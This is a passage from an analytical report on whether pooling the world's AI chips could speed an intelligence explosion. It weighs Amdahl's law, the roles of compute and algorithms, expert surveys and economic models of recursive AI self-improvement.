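The possible lines of communication also multiply quickly as a group grows. A group of n agents has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and about 32 trillion for eight million. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried groups of 1 to 32 agents on web programming and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of around eight. The experiment measured token use, not the quality of the work, so it is weaker evidence than the others.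 An organisation can restrict who talks to whom, as companies do, but information then takes longer to reach everyone who needs it.

### Work that more copies can't speed up

Some parts of a project have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the greatest possible speedup. If f is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and p is the number of processors, or here copies, then, in the form given by *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026),

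speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ p)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) illustrates the effect with hardware design. If writing a design takes 20 per cent of a project's time and AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even instant writing would make it 1.25 times faster. The table applies the law to teams of copies and compares them with one copy working alone.

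| Share of the work that can proceed in parallel | 100 copies | 870,000 copies | 8 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8× | 5× | 5× |
| 99% | 50× | 100× | 100× |
| 99.99% | 99× | 9,900× | 10,000× |
| 99.9999% | 100× | 465,000× | 889,000× |

If one ten-thousandth of the work can't be split among copies, going from OpenAI's copies to the whole pool makes almost no difference to the speed. If only a millionth can't be split, the speed would still not double with nine times as many copies. Amdahl's law, which sets this limit, applies to a single project of fixed size, and a developer could use the extra copies on other projects. But Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence concerns groups that work on a single problem, so the limit applies there.

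Some problems seem to be inherently sequential because each step needs the result of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) give physical simulations and some mathematical reasoning as examples in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Physical processes also slow much of science. Chemical reactions take a certain time, and Genewein and colleagues note that researchers need observations because they can't simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely enough over long periods.

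This kind of waiting would slow human experts too, so it wouldn't stop an AI from outperforming them, but it does make a tenfold speedup hard to reach. If a ten-year human project includes two years of experiments that nobody can shorten or run in parallel, no number of copies of the AI could finish it more than five times as fast.

Duplicated effort also limits parallel work. Trammell points out that a factory can double its output by doing everything twice, but discovering the same idea twice is worth hardly more than discovering it once. More researchers speed up progress only if they have different useful things to do. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents, but only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into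 the same problem soon, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

Trammell builds these limits into a theory of technological progress. He argues that the useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work, which he calls parallelisation technology. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before the next one could build on it. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

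Unlike human researchers, new AI copies would not need years of education, and they could read one another's records directly. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could therefore greatly raise the number that can usefully work together. But there would still be a limit, and a fast-growing population of copies could reach it.

The outcome then depends on how fast the technology for working in parallel improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as the usual models of an intelligence explosion predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Burtsev (2026) similarly finds, in *Recursive Criticality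 of AI Self-Improvement*, that more research can't speed up self-improvement indefinitely unless developers also shorten the time it takes to turn improvements into a new system.

Trammell claims only that these limits could delay a singularity, and he says hardly anyone has studied how large they are. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when the added agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. The largest team in Wang and colleagues' experiments had 100 agents, while the pool in the example could run 8 million.

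## Whether compute or algorithms limit AI progress

Pooling gives a developer more computing power but the same algorithms, so its value depends on which of the two limits AI progress. Between 2014 and 2023, increases in compute seem to have improved language models more than better algorithms did. But by the best-known estimate, algorithms also improved about threefold a year, so a ninefold increase in compute equals roughly two years of that progress. The two contributions are hard to separate because the transformer, the most important new algorithm of the period, helps much more when a developer has a lot of compute.

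### The case for compute

The best-known statement of the compute-first position is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but the gains level off and a simpler method that can use more computing power eventually overtakes these programs.

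His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American military research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

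In each case, somebody had to find a method that could use the extra computing power. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Today's language models use both, so pooling computing power should help them. But Sutton was describing what happens as computing gets cheaper over years or decades, and he doesn't estimate how much a sudden increase would achieve.

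The blogger Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 just after GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had a design that Branwen considered obsolete, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. His "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can train larger and larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. He thought DeepMind held a weaker hypothesis and expected to invent the algorithms for human-level AI one by one, then enlarge each of them. The strict version of the claim about pooling needs the strong hypothesis, because under the weak one some of the algorithms might still be missing when the chips were pooled.

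Branwen also argued that small reductions in a model's error could bring large gains in ability. A model that learns to predict text first picks up which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar, and these account for most of the fall in its error. The remaining mistakes are rare but serious. By his estimate, guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's error, although no human reader would miss the mistake. He estimated human error at about 0.7 bits per character and reasoned that a model could match it only by understanding causes, motives and logic.

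If Branwen is right, the pooled run's small reduction in total loss could matter a lot. But he admitted that the argument had never convinced him by itself, because it doesn't show that a model would get that far with a realistic amount of text and compute. GPT-3's results changed his mind, though he said he didn't know what a model with hundreds of times more compute could do.

### How much each contributed in the past

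Researchers from Epoch AI and MIT later tried to measure the two contributions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had taken the same few tests of text prediction. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and added a yearly improvement to its two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

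effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

A recent model then counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The best-fitting values of a and b imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, accounting for nearly 60 per cent of the combined growth measured in powers of ten.

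Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in the models' predictions came from scale and how much from algorithms. The effect of a larger model depends on how good its algorithms already are, so they averaged each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. By this method, larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The table shows three of their comparisons. The recurrent network and the LSTM are older designs that read a passage one word at a time, while a transformer compares all the words with one another.

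| Models compared | Larger models and more text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Ho and colleagues write that "the increase in compute made an even larger contribution". Under the paper's definition, doubling compute has the same effect as doubling algorithmic efficiency. Compute contributed more because developers increased it more, especially after 2018. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so algorithms' falling share in the table probably reflects heavier spending on chips.

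The study cannot easily separate the effects of algorithms and compute, because developers usually adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time. It counts better training data as algorithmic progress and leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training. The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data differ by that much. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

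### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but testing all the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to only about 76-fold.

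They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's reducible error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093, so lowering it from 3.4 to 2.5 required about a 27-fold increase in compute. The same reduction required about a 100-fold increase for the LSTM.

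A modern transformer and one without the improvements made after 2017 followed almost parallel scaling curves, so those improvements save about the same share of compute at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 352-fold, and the total gain from algorithmic progress since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The transformer and the rule of increasing model size and training text in equal proportion account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research would have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would have brought.

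Branwen had suggested that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well and that transformers were mostly "about efficiency". If an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, needed at least 352 times as much compute as a transformer at GPT-3's scale, as the new figures suggest, matching GPT-3 with one would have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. No developer is thought to have used that much before Grok 3 in 2025. Without the transformer's efficiency, the same ability might have arrived about five years later.

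These extrapolations go far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is more than 100,000 times what is needed to train a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes still account for most of the progress if the gap between the curves is 25 per cent larger or smaller than they measured.

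The result makes compute more important in explaining past progress, but it doesn't make pooling more powerful than the scaling laws predict. Those laws already describe transformers, so they include whatever transformers gain from scale. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. Successive models that use a sparse design appear to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

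Pooling could also help if researchers already know of a method that works badly in small trials but overtakes the transformer at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider such methods possible and warn that developers might not recognise them without using a lot of compute. Suppose one had the same kind of advantage over the transformer that the transformer has over the LSTM. By the curves above, nine times the compute would make that advantage about 2.4 times as large, and 110 times would make it about six times as large. This would satisfy the strict version of the claim, since the method would already exist, but the developer would have to identify it before committing the whole pool to one run.

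### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. A 22,000-fold gain in nine years is about threefold a year, while the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues gives 2.1-fold. Their figures imply only about 1.3-fold a year at 10^16 FLOP, so the estimated rate depends heavily on how much compute the models use.

Statistical uncertainty explains some of the range. When Ho and colleagues combined their ten best-fitting formulas, the 95 per cent range for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. These correspond to gains of about 250-fold and 1.6-fold a year, so their data can't rule out even the highest published estimates.

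Estimates also differ in what they include. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, and their data end in 2023, before the shift to reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That shift alone would be more than three times the usual annual gain if it were counted in one year, but it would add much less per year if spread over several. Some researchers credit data instead. Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data".

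Falling prices are separate evidence that developers can get the same performance with fewer resources. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running models at a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Better hardware and competition between companies caused part of the fall. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, algorithms and competition together account for the remaining fall of about 3.3- to 6.7-fold a year.

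The price of running a model is a poor guide to the cost of training it, because a developer can spend more on training to make a small model good enough to replace a large one. Reproducing an ability that another company has already demonstrated is also easier than producing a new one. According to the same study, much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Compute may therefore be scarce at the frontier even when cheap models match last year's best.

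The effects of better algorithms and better hardware are easier to separate in older fields of computing. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. The researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

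Better algorithms have improved image recognition without more hardware. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, using modern training methods but keeping its size the same, its error rate fell by 60 per cent. Pooling computing power can't provide such gains, because they come from methods that were unknown when the original systems were built.

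### The efficiency of the brain

The human brain is the main evidence that much better algorithms exist. A human body uses about 100 watts, including physical activity, according to a note by Yudkowsky and Soares in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. An H100 chip with its share of the surrounding equipment needs about 1,450 watts, as much as 14 or 15 people. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres used as much power as the bodies of 19 million people.

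As in their reply to Altman, Yudkowsky and Soares take this gap as a sign that better algorithms and chip designs could make AI far more efficient. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the brain, thinks a better algorithm could need little hardware. If he is right, the world may already have far more chips than a superintelligence requires.

Energy use is a weak argument for this view because it reflects the hardware as well as the algorithm. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, one H100 matches it in raw speed, and the difference in power use comes from how neurons and chips work physically. A better comparison is the compute used for learning, which by that estimate is about 10^24 FLOP over a human lifetime. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Grok 4 stores more facts than any person, but a person can learn many jobs that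 it can't do.

People also learn from very little data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the scaling laws of AI models to the brain and finds that a network of its size should ideally learn from about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. An AI that learned as well as a brain might therefore get far beyond human level just by learning from more data. Training on 10,000 lifetimes of data would take about 10^28 FLOP. The pool could do that in less than three weeks, but OpenAI's own chips could do it in about five and a half months.

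Evolution may have done part of the brain's learning in advance. If so, a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP understates the computation needed to produce a capable adult. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not when researchers will find one. Until they do, extra chips can only run existing algorithms.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, is the largest survey to ask about the causes of progress. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered at least one question. Most questions went to a random part of the sample.

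*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey question on five inputs to AI progress: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. But they considered all five inputs important, and Grace and colleagues conclude that the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

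The question's wording favoured computing because it described a larger cut to computing than to the other inputs. It halved the other inputs, but for computing it made the fall in costs about half as large on a logarithmic scale. If hardware per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, it improves about 58-fold in a decade, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is about 7.6-fold. Respondents who followed the wording were therefore comparing half as much research with less than a seventh as much computing per dollar, so someone who thought the two inputs equally important could easily have ranked computing first. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the group kept this wording to match its earlier surveys, which had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

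Many respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues found far more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and an answer of 100 per cent means that half as much of one input would have prevented all progress. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both chips and researchers, and researchers produce the algorithms. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that compute mattered more than research, though it is better evidence that experts disagree about which inputs mattered most.

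An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), covers a scenario closer to pooling, in which AI researchers have unlimited computing resources. About 51 per cent of the experts surveyed expected this to at least double the pace of AI research. The rest expected a smaller effect, even though unlimited computing would far exceed all the world's chips combined. The question was about the speed of research, so it bears on the looser version of the claim, and the experts answered it before GPT-3 persuaded many people of the value of scale.

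The 2023 survey also asked AI researchers to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better at all professions within two years. The median answer was 10 per cent, rising to 60 per cent for thirty years. Most respondents therefore considered even a two-year takeoff unlikely, although the question allowed for new algorithms and chips.

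### What each position means for pooling

If compute limits AI progress, pooling is about as useful as it can be, but the gain is still no larger than the increase in compute. Nine times the chips would give a developer nine times the effective compute, and abilities such as the length of tasks a model can complete would grow by less than ninefold. The developer might also run short of something else before it had used all the chips well. For example, the 110-fold run would already need roughly the world's whole usable stock of public text.

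The table shows how long algorithms alone would take to provide the same increases in effective compute at different rates of progress.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Time to match 9 times the compute | Time to match 110 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 years | 6.3 years |
| 3-fold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 60-fold a year (highest estimates) | 6 months | 14 months |

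The faster algorithms improve, the sooner other developers could match the pooled system without the pooled computing power. A pooled training run would take at least four months, including trials. In that time, algorithms would become about 1.4 times as efficient if their efficiency grew threefold a year, and almost four times as efficient if it grew 60-fold a year. A developer that froze its methods to start the run would miss those gains.

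If superintelligence requires a better algorithm, adding chips to current methods would produce a somewhat better version of the same kind of system. The pool could still help researchers look for the algorithm by running more experiments, though how much would depend on how far compute can replace researchers. Once somebody found an algorithm that needed as little hardware as Byrnes thinks possible, the takeoff could begin on the chips that one company already uses. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would match the raw speed of about 1.7 million human brains, assuming each brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second.

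## Whether more compute would set off self-sustaining AI progress

A developer with the pooled chips could search for better algorithms by using some chips to run experiments and others to run AI systems that do research. Each better algorithm would let the same chips do more of both. A *software intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In economists' models of this loop, extra chips speed up progress but, with a few exceptions, don't determine whether it accelerates or fades.

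### The feedback loop as an equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and F combines them into one measure of research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. θ is a constant for overall productivity.

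Research effort has a standard form from economics:

F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, and a large supply of one is of little use without the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

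The loop closes once AI can fully replace human AI researchers. Research labour is then

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the effective compute needed to run one AI researcher. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

Whitfill and Wu show that growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Compute and researchers | Condition for explosive growth |
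|---|---|
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |
| Borderline case (σ = 1) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

If compute and researchers are substitutes, AI researchers can eventually supply almost all the research effort, so better algorithms feed back into research at full strength, λ. In the borderline case between substitutes and complements, compute keeps a constant share of the work, which weakens the feedback. If they are complements, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

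With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, for instance, the total is 1.1 for substitutes, so progress would explode. The total is 0.75 for the borderline case and 0.4 for complements, so progress would fade in both.

### How well researchers can replace compute

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the prices of compute and labour between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies buy much more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

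Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. At that value, an explosion would require only that φ + λ exceed 1.

Their other estimate uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, instead of total research compute. They calculate this by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, then adjusting for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

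The estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff.

The table shows how the estimates of σ change with the data or the method.

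| Data or method | Total research compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, so under the adjusted prices both estimates imply that compute and researchers are complements.

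The figures for research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Epoch AI's figures for the same year suggest that research used more compute than training, with final training runs accounting for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The estimate of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but it would change if the ratio had shifted over the decade.

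### The case against a compute bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson considers the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. But a bottleneck can still allow a great deal of acceleration. In a version of the note on another site, he calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

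That ceiling depends heavily on σ. If compute and labour have equal weight and start at equal levels, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The increase is twofold when σ is 0.5, 32-fold at 0.83 and 512-fold at 0.9. Pooling would raise the ceiling in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so ninefold at most. Extra chips therefore help research most if compute is the bottleneck, but in that case the loop can't sustain itself without still more chips.

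Better algorithms could also loosen the bottleneck. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then grow in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion would again be φ + λ > 1. This effect doesn't occur in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, because better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier models more powerful by the same factor. The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability or must keep testing ideas on models close to the best ones.

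The past decade somewhat supports Davidson's side. Compute grew much faster than research staff, so if the two were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have severely slowed progress, but Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress up to 2023. The evidence is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number grew much more slowly than total compute.

### Efficiency and capability

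Whitfill and Wu's equation starts with an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a period in which AI can do only part of the work. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

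Tadepalli distinguishes improvements in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve quickly enough.

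He measures each by its returns, meaning the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (For capability, what has to double is the most research that could be done if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back.) Progress accelerates if both returns are above 1. Efficiency returns are

growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

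These are annual growth rates on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to increases of about 2.5-fold in efficiency and 2.4-fold in research staff.

Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45 by combining the growth in METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to humans. His estimate relies on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including shorter tasks, down to one hour, would lower the returns to about 1.4, which would still be enough for an explosion.

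Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and describe past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

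The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that reasonable changes in the data reverse the result. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.8. The estimate also includes past gains that developers might not be able to repeat with a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli calculates from the work of Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale grew by only 0.09 a year between 2012 and 2023. If only those gains counted, the returns would be about 0.1.

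Tadepalli's model doesn't include compute for experiments, and its chips are used only to run AI researchers. He also assumes that humans always do some of the work, so his results don't cover fully automated research. They also don't cover an explosion driven by AI that is better than any human at judging which ideas to pursue.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use recent data to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

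return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for progress to sustain itself.

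Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

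The feedback seems to be getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call their estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

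In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors gained more from additional spending, with each 1 per cent increase in speed costing roughly $2,500. If agents run out of ideas this quickly in other research, nine times as many of them would add little.

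Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. If a system needs two programs that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that program's compute use to zero would make the whole system only twice as efficient. Nobody has measured how soon limits like this would stop an acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but note that this would be expensive.

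### Why pooling changes the speed but not the direction

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, and both of Tadepalli's, depend on how strongly progress responds to research effort (λ) and to earlier progress. None of them includes the number of chips. Once AI does nearly all the research, having nine times as many chips to run both experiments and AI researchers would multiply research effort by nine and the speed of progress by 9^λ. Algorithms would go through the same stages sooner, but pooling wouldn't sustain progress that would otherwise fade.

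In Tadepalli's model, extra chips speed up AI progress only while efficiency limits it more than the tasks left to humans do. If those tasks are the main limit, adding chips eventually stops making progress any faster.

A higher speed could still matter a lot for a takeoff measured in months. The table shows how long algorithms would take to become 100 times as efficient if AI did all the research and began by improving them threefold a year. It assumes that dA/dt, where A is algorithmic efficiency, is proportional to A^0.8 for fading progress, A for steady progress and A^1.2 for explosive progress.

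| Type of progress | No pooling | Pooling with λ = 0.5 (3 times as fast) | Pooling with λ = 1 (9 times as fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 6.9 years | 2.3 years | 9 months |
| Steady | 4.2 years | 17 months | 6 months |
| Explosive | 2.7 years | 11 months | 4 months |

Progress could therefore be very fast for a time even as it fades. The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that nine times as many AI researchers never duplicate one another's work and that experiments take a ninth as long. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would lengthen a model's time horizon only about eightfold, if it has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute.

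Some researchers expect a rapid intelligence explosion even without pooling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Pooling could shorten that time further, but the explosion would already have begun on one company's chips.

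If compute and researchers are complements, pooling could also restart an acceleration that had stalled for lack of experiments. Suppose the developer used all the new chips for experiments, so that it had nine times as much compute for them. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms, so once the algorithms became nine times more efficient, experimental compute per researcher would fall back to its earlier level and progress would slow again.

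### Thresholds that could change the result

The equations treat compute as divisible into any number of experiments. If a useful experiment needs some minimum amount of compute, a developer with too few chips can't run one, and pooling could make that research possible.

Pooling would make an experiment possible within 100 days only if the experiment needed more compute than OpenAI's own chips could supply in that time, but no more than the pool could. The pool could then complete at most nine such experiments in 100 days, and only one if each needed nearly all of its capacity. That is too few for a fast takeoff unless a handful of results led to an enormous improvement.

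If small experiments are enough, both developers can run many of them. If each experiment used a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, OpenAI could run about 12,000 in 100 days and the pool about 110,000. The minimum size of a useful experiment might also rise with the size of the best models. Pooling would then allow nine times as many useful experiments at first, but if the developer went on to train a model with nine times as much compute, the number would fall back to where it started.

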